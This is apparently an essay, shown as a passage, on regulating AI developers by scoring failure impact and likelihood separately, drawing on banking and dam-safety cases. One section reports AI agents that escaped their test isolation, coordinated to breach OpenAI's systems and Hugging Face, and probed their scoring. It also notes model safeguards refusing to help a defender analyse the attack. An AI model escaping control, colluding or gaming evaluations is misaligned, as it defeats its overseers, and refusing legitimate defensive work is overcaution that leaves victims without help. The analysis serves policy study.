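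The Bank of England separates the two judgements more strictly. Its Prudential Regulation Authority puts each firm in one of five categories by the damage its failure could do, and in one of five stages by how close it is to failing. The category has no effect on the stage. As a firm moves through the stages, supervisors restrict what it does and prepare to wind it up. Before the Authority took over the supervision of British banks' soundness in 2013, the previous regulator multiplied impact by probability.

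### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it ran short of cash, and in September customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. This was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The government nationalised the bank five months later.

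The Financial Services Authority (FSA) classed Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, as a high-impact firm. But early in 2006 an FSA panel decided that the bank deserved the lightest regime available, The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reported. Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008) reported that the bank's supervisors had proposed a full review every two years, but senior FSA managers changed this to every three. The FSA did not require a detailed financial analysis for such decisions, so the panel could not see how unusual the bank's funding was.

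In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of its internal auditors' findings. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reported that supervisors had held only eight of their regular meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, and five of the eight were on a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a programme of actions to reduce its risks. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reported that three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked on the bank permanently.

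Multiplying impact by probability was only part of the problem. The auditors also found missing records and supervisors who did not understand their own procedures. Until mid-2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers had handled the bank. The longer gap between reviews may not have mattered, because even a two-year cycle would have put the next full review in February 2008, five months after the run. Only a yearly review, which the auditors recommended for high-impact firms, would have come before the run. The FSA's board pointed out that even adequate supervision might not have saved the bank, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

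Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is a better test of the method, because its supervisors mostly did what the FSA expected of them. From 2006 the FSA offered well-run, cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend" of less frequent assessments, more reliance on their own managers and sometimes lower capital requirements. RBS received the dividend in its 2006 and 2007 assessments, and in October 2008 it needed emergency funding from the Bank of England. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* called the dividend a flawed idea, because it could reward a firm for controls that should have been "the non-negotiable minimum acceptable standard". The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008, so it misjudged the likelihood of failure at the banks where a mistake would do the most damage.

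### A floor set by impact

After Northern Rock, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisory staff for each high-impact firm, as 4NI's *FSA admits failings over Northern Rock* reported. A general version of the rule is:

attention = minimum for the impact class + extra for weakness

The number of extra supervisors assigned for weakness can be zero but never negative, so a favourable judgement of a bank's risk cannot take its supervision below the floor. Under PAIRS, a bank with an impact index of 225 and an overall risk of 2.0 has an attention index of 60. If supervisors lower their estimate of its risk to 1.0, the index falls to 15, and a regulator that assigned staff in proportion to the index would withdraw three-quarters of the bank's supervisors. With a floor of twelve supervisors and up to eight more for weakness, the same judgement could remove at most eight of the twenty.

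The rule treats the two kinds of mistake differently because they have different consequences. If supervisors wrongly think a sound company is weak, they inspect it more often and will probably discover the mistake. If they wrongly think a weak company is sound and stay away, they may not find out until it fails.

A floor makes the regulator spend money supervising some companies that turn out to be safe. In the earlier example of two AI developers, supervising the safer one cost €80 million a year and prevented only €50 million of expected damage. But that calculation assumed the developer had a 0.1% chance of failure. If the true chance were 0.2%, supervision would prevent €100 million of expected damage, more than it cost. A regulator that might easily be wrong by a factor of two has good reason to accept the cost where a failure would do enormous damage.

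The minimum number of supervisors also has to be high enough to make a difference. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister that its supervision was proportionate, and mentioned that only six people supervised HSBC. A minimum of six would have changed very little, and the FSA later judged that level of staffing severely deficient.

### Dams

American dam safety offers an example outside finance. The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams lists a dam's hazard class and, where an inspector has assessed it, its condition. A dam has high hazard potential if its failure could kill people. *Vital Statistics, Facts and Images*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, explains that the class describes the consequences of failure whatever the dam's condition. A new, well-built dam above a town is therefore still high-hazard.

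RecallCheck's *Dam Safety Data* lists 92,628 dams in a spring 2026 copy of the inventory: 16,901 are high-hazard, 11,361 are significant-hazard (the middle class), 60,340 are low-hazard, and 4,026 have no class. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2026) reports that 2,522 high-hazard dams, about 15%, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2025. ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States* has a fuller breakdown for the 13,421 high-hazard dams that state governments regulated in 2023.

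| Condition | High-hazard dams under state regulation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 4,770 | 36% |
| Fair | 4,663 | 35% |
| Poor | 2,027 | 15% |
| Unsatisfactory | 407 | 3% |
| Not rated | 1,554 | 12% |

The two ratings lead to different work. A dam in poor condition needs repairs, while people who live below a high-hazard dam need an evacuation plan even if the dam is in perfect condition. In 2016, 79% of state-regulated high-hazard dams had an emergency plan.

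The number of high-hazard dams has grown by 20% since 2012, mostly because of new development downstream, according to ASCE. Many of these dams became high-hazard without any structural change. A score combining damage and likelihood would have risen for them just as if their concrete had cracked. An AI developer's combined score could also rise if hospitals and power companies came to depend on an unaltered model.

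Neither rating protects anyone unless somebody acts on it. In 2021 engineers estimated that repairing Minnesota's Rapidan Dam would cost more than $15 million. Inspectors rated it poor in 2023, and the ground supporting one end of it gave way after heavy rain in June 2024 (ASCE, 2025). Officials also fall behind on the inspections that a dam's hazard class requires. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 32% of the significant- and high-hazard dams built with help from a federal conservation agency and still within their planned lifespan were overdue for inspection in August 2024.

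### Two scores for AI developers

No government appears to use such a scheme for AI developers, but the one for dams and banks could be adapted fairly easily. An impact class would set each developer's minimum duties, and a separate assessment of its safety practice could add duties but never remove any. The table shows one possible version.

| Impact class | Minimum duties | Extra steps after a poor safety assessment |
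|---|---|---|
| High | Outside tests before each release, strong protection of model weights, yearly inspection | Inspection within a month, a binding repair plan, a halt to new releases in serious cases |
| Medium | A published safety framework, incident reports, inspection every three years | Inspection within three months, a binding repair plan |
| Low | Incident reports | Written questions, followed by an inspection if the answers are inadequate |

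Suppose a high-impact developer discovers that an employee has copied its model weights. Its safety assessment gets worse, so inspectors arrive within a month, but its class stays the same. Once it fixes the problem, only the yearly inspections continue. A medium-impact developer that plans to release a far more capable model would move up a class and take on the stricter duties before the release, even if its safety practice had always been excellent.

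Keeping two separate scores avoids a loop in which the law makes a developer improve its security and the improvement then exempts it from the law. Careful developers are still spared the extra inspections.

The scheme can use weak evidence because the first consequence of a poor assessment is mild. A low grade in the AI Safety Index, which is based mostly on public documents, would be a bad reason to block a model's release but a reasonable one to send an inspector. The regulator could then base any harsher step on what the inspector found. A developer that discloses too little to be rated would also get a visit, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a missing score counts as a zero.

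### If others merge the scores anyway

Journalists, voters and legislators may want a single list, and if the regulator doesn't produce one, someone else can. This has already happened with dams. *Dam Failure Explorer*, a private project, uses the inventory's data to score every high-hazard dam's risk from 0 to 100, with the condition assessment making up 35% of the score. The AP news agency kept the hazard and condition ratings separate, and counted more than 2,200 dams that were both high-hazard and in poor or unsatisfactory condition. AP's approach is more useful to someone who lives below one of these dams, and a regulator could encourage it by publishing a table that shows each developer's impact class and safety assessment.

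An outsider's combined score does limited harm while the separate ratings remain public, because readers can check how the outsider weighted them. If the regulator published only the combined score, nobody could recover the separate ratings from it. APRA prevented the problem by forbidding companies to reveal their ratings, mainly because it feared that a bad rating would cause customers to lose confidence. That fear is a weaker reason for secrecy with AI developers than with banks.

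Legislators are a greater worry because they can merge the scores in law. The FSA introduced its regulatory dividend while ministers were pressing for lighter regulation to keep London competitive. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". A government that wanted to attract AI companies could similarly exempt those with good safety ratings from outside testing. Two scores would not prevent this, but if the statute set the minimum duties, the government would at least have to change the law openly rather than pressure the regulator.

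The regulator itself will sometimes need one number. The FDIC has to merge its scores because a bank can only pay one premium, and a regulator with thirty inspectors has to decide where to send each one. If checking every developer's minimum duties took twenty inspectors, the regulator could use an index like APRA's to assign the other ten. If it then wrongly judged a high-impact developer to be safe, that developer would get fewer of those ten but would keep all the inspectors guaranteed by its impact class.

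## Whether damage and likelihood can be told apart in an AI developer

A regulator that scores damage and likelihood separately has to decide which facts about a company count toward each score. This is mostly easy for banks, because a bank's failure is a fairly definite event. A bank fails when it cannot pay what it owes, or when the authorities step in because it soon won't be able to.

An AI developer can fail in several ways that have little in common. A fact that affects only the damage from one kind of failure can affect the likelihood of another.

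### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What mainly sets the likelihood | What mainly sets the damage | A safeguard that changes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency or a long outage | The company's finances; its dependence on a few data centres | How many customers rely on its models and how quickly they can switch | Spare capacity at a second data centre |
| Serious misuse of a released model | How many people try; how often safeguards stop them | How much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway | Monitoring that blocks requests and closes accounts |
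| Theft of a model | Security; how badly thieves want the model | What the thief can do with it | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model |
| An AI system acting against its developer's intentions | How the developer trained it; the controls around it | Which systems it can reach; how long it runs before someone stops it | Alerts that let staff halt it |

The AI developer failure most like a bank's is insolvency or a long outage. In their paper on regulating companies rather than models, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems with large financial institutions. A system with hundreds of millions of users would handle billions of dollars of commerce a day, and an attack on it could make countless other systems malfunction even if the model could not cause a catastrophe itself. The Basel Committee's idea of substitutability applies directly. An outage would do little harm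 to a hospital that can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon, but a hospital that has built its records system around a single model might lose weeks. Damage and likelihood are easy to tell apart for this kind of failure, because having more customers makes an outage worse but barely changes the chance of a data centre fire that could cause one.

Damage and likelihood are much harder to separate for misuse, because a model's capability affects both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criminal group that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and draft convincing fake messages to smaller companies. AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, so the group can attack and succeed more often. A more capable model therefore raises both the number of successful attacks and the harm one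 attack can do.

Someone who steals a model can use it without the developer's monitoring and can usually retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The damage then depends almost entirely on what the model can do, so good security makes theft less likely but does very little to limit the damage. A more capable model is also more worth stealing, so capability raises both the damage and the likelihood. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a thief may not even need the model, since a stolen research method could let a foreign adversary build powerful models of its own. They also imagine a developer with a highly capable model that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. Someone with both could do harm that would be impossible with either alone, so a regulator that scored each model separately and added up the results would underestimate the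 damage.

When an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, its capability also affects both the likelihood of failure and the damage. A more capable system finds more ways around its controls and can do more once past them. An alert makes failure less likely if it stops the system before it escapes, but only limits the damage if it comes an hour later, when the system is already out.

### Damage before and after safeguards

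Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. Each has its own likelihood and damage. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a company estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, and repeats the process until the risk is acceptable. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the residual figure, because customers will use the model with its safeguards on.

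A damage score on the Basel model needs something closer to the inherent figure. The Basel Committee ignores capital, a bank's main protection, because it assumes that the bank has already failed. The equivalent for an AI developer is to assume that its safeguards have failed and estimate the damage that would result.

Without this assumption, the developer's precautions affect the damage score and the regulator counts them twice. In the earlier example of two equally capable developers, the first developer's monitoring stopped 90% of attempted attacks and the second's stopped 50%. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year with each model, and each successful attack does €5 billion of damage.

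| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage before safeguards | €50 billion | €50 billion |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Yearly damage after safeguards | €5 billion | €25 billion |
| Damage after safeguards × share that succeed | €0.5 billion | €12.5 billion |

If a regulator multiplied the damage after safeguards by a likelihood score that also reflected the monitoring, the second developer would look 25 times as dangerous as the first, when it is really five times as dangerous.

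The regulator can consider which protections would survive the failure it is scoring, rather than assume that all of them have failed. If the model is stolen, the developer's filters and monitoring are gone, but the model still lacks whatever knowledge the developer left out of its training. In an outage, the hospital still has its own backup plan. A workable rule would be to assume that the developer's controls have failed, and to take as given the model's abilities and other people's preparations.

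Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no model is safe in itself, and that safety usually belongs to the systems and processes around a model. This suggests the objection that a score for a model without its safeguards describes a product nobody sells. That is a good reason not to base release decisions on inherent risk, but a weaker reason to reject a damage score, because someone who stole the model would have it without the safeguards, and developers sometimes run it that way during tests. The residual figure also depends on knowing how well safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues consider the evidence on that severely limited, since many safeguards are new and some have no record of sustained use in real conditions.

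### Whether every leading developer gets the same worst case

If a regulator assumes that the safeguards have failed, it is hard to decide how much damage to assume. Any leading model might help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, so the regulator could assign the same catastrophe to every leading developer. The ranking would then only show which companies are above a threshold.

The Basel Committee avoids this problem by comparing quantities such as payments and cross-border debts, which differ from bank to bank. It chose these indicators partly because it considered them more robust than the available models for estimating systemic importance.

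An AI regulator could do something similar by fixing the scenario and measuring how far attackers get with each model. Suppose the scenario is that ten skilled criminals have had each developer's best model for thirty days without safeguards. The regulator hires experts to play the criminals and attack replicas of 100 real computer networks. They break into 60 networks with developer A's model, 55 with B's and 15 with C's. The test separates C from the other two, whereas speculation about the worst case would have ranked all three equally. The gap between A and B is too small to mean much, so they belong in the same class.

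Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests of this kind measure what a model can do and cannot by themselves measure risk. That matters less for a damage score, which should largely measure what a model can do. Other weaknesses they describe are more serious. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than a later user would, and small changes in the wording of a task can change the result. A developer that ran its own tests could therefore lower its damage score by testing less thoroughly, which would make its model look less dangerous than it is. The regulator would need to use the same testers, with the same budget, for every company.

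Some ties would remain, and they may be appropriate. If two companies' models could do comparably catastrophic harm, both companies should have the strictest minimum duties, and placing them in one of three impact classes doesn't require knowing which is slightly worse. The assumption therefore works for sorting developers into broad classes. It would be a poor basis for anything as finely graded as a capital surcharge, because breaking into four times as many networks does not mean doing four times as much harm.

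### Why more users mean more incidents

The number of people who use a developer's models looks like a measure of damage. For misuse, it is at least as much a measure of likelihood. If each use has a chance p of causing a serious incident, and people use the model n times a year, the expected number of incidents is n × p. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance of at least one incident in a year is:

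1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Invented developer | Uses per year | Chance of an incident per use | Expected incidents per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and careless | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| Large and careless | 50 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.5 | 39% |
| Large and careful | 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

The large, careful developer is one-fifth as likely as the small, careless one to have an incident on any given use, but about ten times as likely to have one overall. Rating the two developers on safety practice would therefore put them in the opposite order from ranking them by how likely an incident is.

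Counting reach twice can also distort a combined score. If every incident does the same damage, a developer with 50 times as many uses as another has 50 times the expected damage, other things being equal. A regulator that counted use in both the damage and likelihood scores, then multiplied them, would put the difference at 2,500 times.

It could avoid this by putting total use in the damage score and only the chance of failure per use in the likelihood score, much as the FDIC charges a rate on each dollar of a bank's assessment base. Likelihood would then mean roughly how careful a company is each time someone uses its model, which is closer to what the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are meant to measure. But this would depart from Basel, because the damage score for misuse would describe a year's harm at a standard rate of failure instead of the harm from a single failure.

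A fixed chance per use is a simplification. Most users will never attempt an attack, and a determined attacker may choose the model with the weakest safeguards, even if few people use it. A developer with many users also sees more attempts at misuse and can learn from them.

When one flaw affects every user at once, the number of users belongs in the damage score alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an attack in which someone hides malicious messages in a model's training data, and the model malfunctions when a later event triggers them. If that happened to a model that thousands of companies depended on, it would be one incident with enormous damage.

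### Models that stay inside the company

Users and revenue reveal little about an unreleased model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

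Outages and public misuse hardly matter for an unreleased model, because it has no outside customers. Theft and unintended behaviour still matter, and they could be more harmful than with a public model because the unreleased one can do more. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." People at both companies have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use. If the companies did so, a damage score based on customers could fall while their most dangerous models became more capable.

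Internal use can also spread a fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a developer uses a model with hidden bad tendencies to build its next models or monitor its security, the fault could reach systems that the original model never touched. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies have become more open about their public releases, but far less is known about how they decide to use a model internally, and some researchers suspect that they may have few rules for it.

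A regulator would therefore need a legal right to ask about unreleased models. It could score a company's most capable model, released or not, along with how many copies the company runs and which systems they can access. Spending is easier to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. This would cover a company before it released anything.

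Averaging the damage scores for the four kinds of failure, as the Basel score averages its five categories, would hide part of the problem. The table gives two invented companies a score from 0 to 500 for the damage each kind of failure would cause.

| | Research company with no public models | Popular chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency or outage | 0 | 450 |
| Misuse | 0 | 250 |
| Theft | 450 | 100 |
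| Unintended behaviour | 450 | 100 |
| Average | 225 | 225 |

The two companies have equal averages, but the research company needs strong security and containment, while the chatbot company mostly needs backup plans for its customers. With a separate impact class for each kind of failure, the regulator could give each company the right duties.

### Sorting the facts of the Hugging Face incident

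During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and the public accounts are detailed enough to try assigning the facts to the damage and likelihood scores.

The safeguards in place belong under likelihood. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, running with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal settings. The settings reduce the likelihood but leave the model's abilities unchanged, so a damage score that assumes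 the safeguards have failed would stay the same. OpenAI designed the test after the incident to look for this behaviour, and the figure may not hold for other kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI's response to early warnings also belongs under likelihood. The company missed or failed to act on several, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

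A damage score concerns what could happen, so the modest harm to Hugging Face is no reason to give OpenAI a low one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an early account, reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. OpenAI said that its own customers' data and services were unaffected. However, if the agents had secretly altered popular models on the platform, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

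Some facts count toward both the damage score and the likelihood score. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they did things no single agent could have, which made a break-in more likely and widened its reach.

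The agents' motive is another such fact. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. This helps explain why they attacked and probably also limited the harm, since they had little reason to destroy anything. The motive is less certain than the numbers, because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to have AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of the more than a thousand very long transcripts.

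Monitoring can affect either the likelihood score or the damage score, depending on whether it raises an alert before or after a breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert that early could have prevented the breach, so it counts towards likelihood. The alert that did set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, about a week after the breach, when it could only limit further damage.

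One safeguard may even have pushed damage and likelihood in opposite directions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Refusing such requests makes misuse less likely, but it can also slow down the victims of an attack and so make the attack more harmful. The added harm was probably small in this case, because Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

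### Banks have the same overlap

A defender of the Basel approach can reply that damage and likelihood overlap in banking too, for example in short-term funding. The Federal Reserve expected that requiring banks to hold enough cash-like assets would reduce both the chance that large banks default and the risk of forced sales.

Preparation for an orderly wind-down has a double effect as well. The Financial Services Forum's *Technical appendix* (2025) considers the rule that G-SIBs must have debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares. It assumes that the rule makes a G-SIB 30% less likely to fail and its failure 10% less harmful. Expected damage falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, of what it was, and the Federal Reserve's formula then gives a lower surcharge:

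change in surcharge = 2.18 × ln(0.63) = −1.0 percentage points

The surcharge drops from 3.0% to 2.0% for a bank whose failure would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's. The Forum then cuts that by a quarter to account for the rules on cash-like assets, which leaves 1.5%, half the original figure. The Forum's members would benefit from the reduction, and the appendix gives no derivation for the 30% and the 10%.

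The calculation still shows when the overlap matters. Swapping the two percentages, so that the rule cut damage by 30% and likelihood by 10%, would give the same surcharge. A regulator that only wants expected damage can therefore ignore which quantity a safeguard changes, provided it counts the whole effect once. A regulator that ranks by damage alone needs to know, because it would credit the bank with a 10% improvement in one case and 30% in the other.

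The Basel Committee deals with the overlap between damage and likelihood by convention. For instance, it tells supervisors to ignore the quality of a country's wind-down arrangements when they adjust a bank's score. An AI regulator could adopt conventions too, but it would depend on them far more. Most of the thirteen Basel indicators, such as payments and assets held for clients, are poor guides to whether a bank is about to fail. But a damage score for AI developers would rely most on capability and reach, and each also changes the likelihood of at least one kind of failure.

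## Whether safety ratings predict failure

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are the obvious candidates for measuring how likely an AI developer is to fail. A regulator could use them to move a developer up or down in a combined ranking, or to decide when to send inspectors under a two-score scheme. Both uses assume that developers with worse ratings are more likely to fail. Nobody has shown this for AI developers, but economists have tested the same assumption for banks against hundreds of failures.

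### What a test would need

Anyone testing a rating has to define failure and choose a time period before looking at the results, for example the closure of a bank within a year of its rating. The test also needs enough failures to learn from. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, write that a statistical model of bank failure typically needs 50 to 100. Different raters should also rank the same companies similarly, because two very different rankings cannot both be right.

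A rating can be accurate in two senses. It is well calibrated if about 2% of the banks it gives a 2% chance of failing do fail, and likewise for other probabilities. It discriminates well if the banks that fail mostly had worse ratings than the banks that survive, even if it gives no probabilities. Discrimination is enough to rank developers by how likely they are to fail, but a regulator that multiplies likelihood by damage needs something closer to calibration, because it has to know whether one developer is twice or ten times as likely to fail as another.

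No AI developer has yet had a catastrophic failure, so neither kind of accuracy can be checked directly. If we count three years for each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, they have about 27 years of operation in total. If every company had a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none in that time (0.9²⁷ = 0.06). The record is therefore barely long enough to rule out a yearly chance of 10%, and too short to tell 1% from 0.01%. At 1% a year, nine companies would take more than 500 years to produce fifty failures.

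### The record of bank examiners' ratings

In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) tested American examiners' CAMELS ratings, which run from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). They used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in their data failed.

| CAMELS rating | Share of all banks | Share of failing banks in their last year |
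|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 70% |

Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within the next three years, while 6% of those rated 4 and 30% of those rated 5 did. A step down the scale therefore adds much more risk near the bottom. *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, which looked at how soon banks fail, also found that a downgrade raises the risk more if the bank was already weak. The AI Safety Index averages letter grades, which treats every step as equally important.

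Correia and colleagues tested how well a bank's rating and age together distinguish banks that fail within a year from those that do not. In a random pair with one bank from each group, the failing bank would be marked as riskier 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One cut-off caught about 75% of failures while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the other banks. A looser one caught close to 90% and wrongly flagged about 5%.

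Those are excellent results, but failure is so rare that most of the flagged banks would still survive. In the study's data, about 0.29% of banks failed within a year, or 29 in every 10,000. The stricter cut-off would catch 22 of those 29 and also flag up to 100 sound banks, while the looser one would catch 26 and flag about 500 sound banks. A regulator could reasonably send an inspector to every bank on either list, but it would not be reasonable to close them all.

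The ratings are much less useful as an early warning. The next table shows how often each method, using only data from before the forecast, picked the failing bank out of a pair.

| Failure occurs | CAMELS rating | Public financial data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% | 86% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% | 79% |

Four to five years ahead, even a bank's loan growth alone predicted failure better than its rating did, at 74%. The banks that had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Between 2000 and 2007, while lending grew at a historic pace, examiners rated unusually few banks 3 or worse. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may have neglected the danger, or may have found it too difficult to restrain businesses that looked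 healthy. This is discouraging for AI, where the leading developers are all growing fast and a regulator needs a long warning because designation is slow.

The one-year figure also overstates how well examiners predict failure, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes. Some state-chartered banks alternate between state examiners and stricter federal ones, so chance partly determined which banks were under federal examiners when the 2008 crisis began. Those banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average probability of failure was 3.4%. A rater who can close a bank will predict closures better than one who can't, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI can close an AI developer. Supervision also causes an error in the other direction, because a bad rating looks like a false alarm when supervisors make the bank raise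 capital and it survives.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

Cole and Gunther ranked 9,880 banks from worst to best by their ratings at the end of 1987. They counted how many of the 244 failures between April 1988 and March 1990 were among the worst-rated 10%. A random order would have put 10% of the failures there. For comparison, they built a model from seven ratios in the banks' published accounts, such as capital and overdue loans, and fitted it to earlier failures.

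| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Failures in the worst-rated 10% | Failures in the model's worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter of 1987 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter of 1987 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 59% | 95% |

A bank's safety rating remained useful for predicting failure for about two quarters after the examination. After that, a simple calculation from the bank's public accounts predicted failure better than the rating did. The calculation still depended on examiners, because they make banks report losses, which keeps the accounts accurate.

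The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest Index on 3 June 2026, so by December that evidence was two quarters old. AI developers probably change faster than banks did in the 1980s, since one new model can alter what a company has to guard against. Regulators also have no quarterly accounts of AI safety that they could use to update a grade between editions.

### Silicon Valley Bank

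Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology companies and held their deposits, was one of the rare banks that failed with a tolerable rating. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its April 2023 review. Most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

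The Federal Reserve's tables show that the bank had an overall CAMELS rating of 2 every year from 2017 to 2021, and a 1 for liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals. In August 2022 examiners lowered the overall rating to 3 and the liquidity rating to 2. Correia and colleagues give the overall rating as 2, but that was out of date when the bank failed. About 13% of failing banks have a rating of 3 or better in their last year, so a miss like this is uncommon but not extremely rare.

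The examiners had noticed much of what was wrong. In November 2021, sixteen months before the run, they told the bank that its stress tests used unsuitable assumptions about depositors and that its emergency funding plan was unrealistic. In May 2022 they found that its board, risk managers and internal auditors were all falling short. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, little of this affected the ratings because examiners let strong profits and the absence of actual losses offset the weaknesses, and because they hesitated to overturn a rating that colleagues had issued a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* adds that the rating the bank had earned when it was smaller influenced how the new team saw it.

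Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors met in January 2023 to discuss its ratings. They planned to lower its rating for sensitivity to market risk and had no concerns about the result, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The bank failed before they finalized the downgrade. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

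The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Judging by their titles, about a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness compared this style of examination to management consulting and argued that examiners should concentrate on the core risks that brought the bank down. A rating of AI developers with 37 indicators or 65 criteria could have the same problem. A company might do well on most of them and still protect its model weights badly, with little effect on its average score.

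The impact score did not indicate the danger either. Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB, and the Federal Reserve applied lighter rules to it than to the eight American G-SIBs. Yet two days after the bank closed, the US government guaranteed all its deposits, insured or not, because it feared that runs would spread. Part of the danger was that other banks had similar bonds and depositors, and none of the thirteen Basel indicators measures how many other banks share a weakness. An AI regulator should expect the same problem if several developers rely on the same safeguard and someone finds a way around it.

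### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was on the list of G-SIBs, and its impact score was right, but the evidence on how likely it was to fail was contradictory. The bank reported capital of 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, comfortably above its requirement. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, and the Swiss National Bank announced that the bank met the capital and liquidity rules for systemically important banks. Four days later they announced its sale to UBS.

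Other evidence had long been bad. The bank's shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022, and in November that year the rating agency S&P cut the rating of the bank's parent company to BBB-, one step above junk. FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had done 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks.

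A likelihood score for Credit Suisse based on capital and liquidity ratios would therefore have looked reassuring until the last week, while one based on inspectors' findings or market prices would have looked poor for months or years. At both banks, the inspectors' specific findings gave a better warning than the headline figures.

### Why raters disagree

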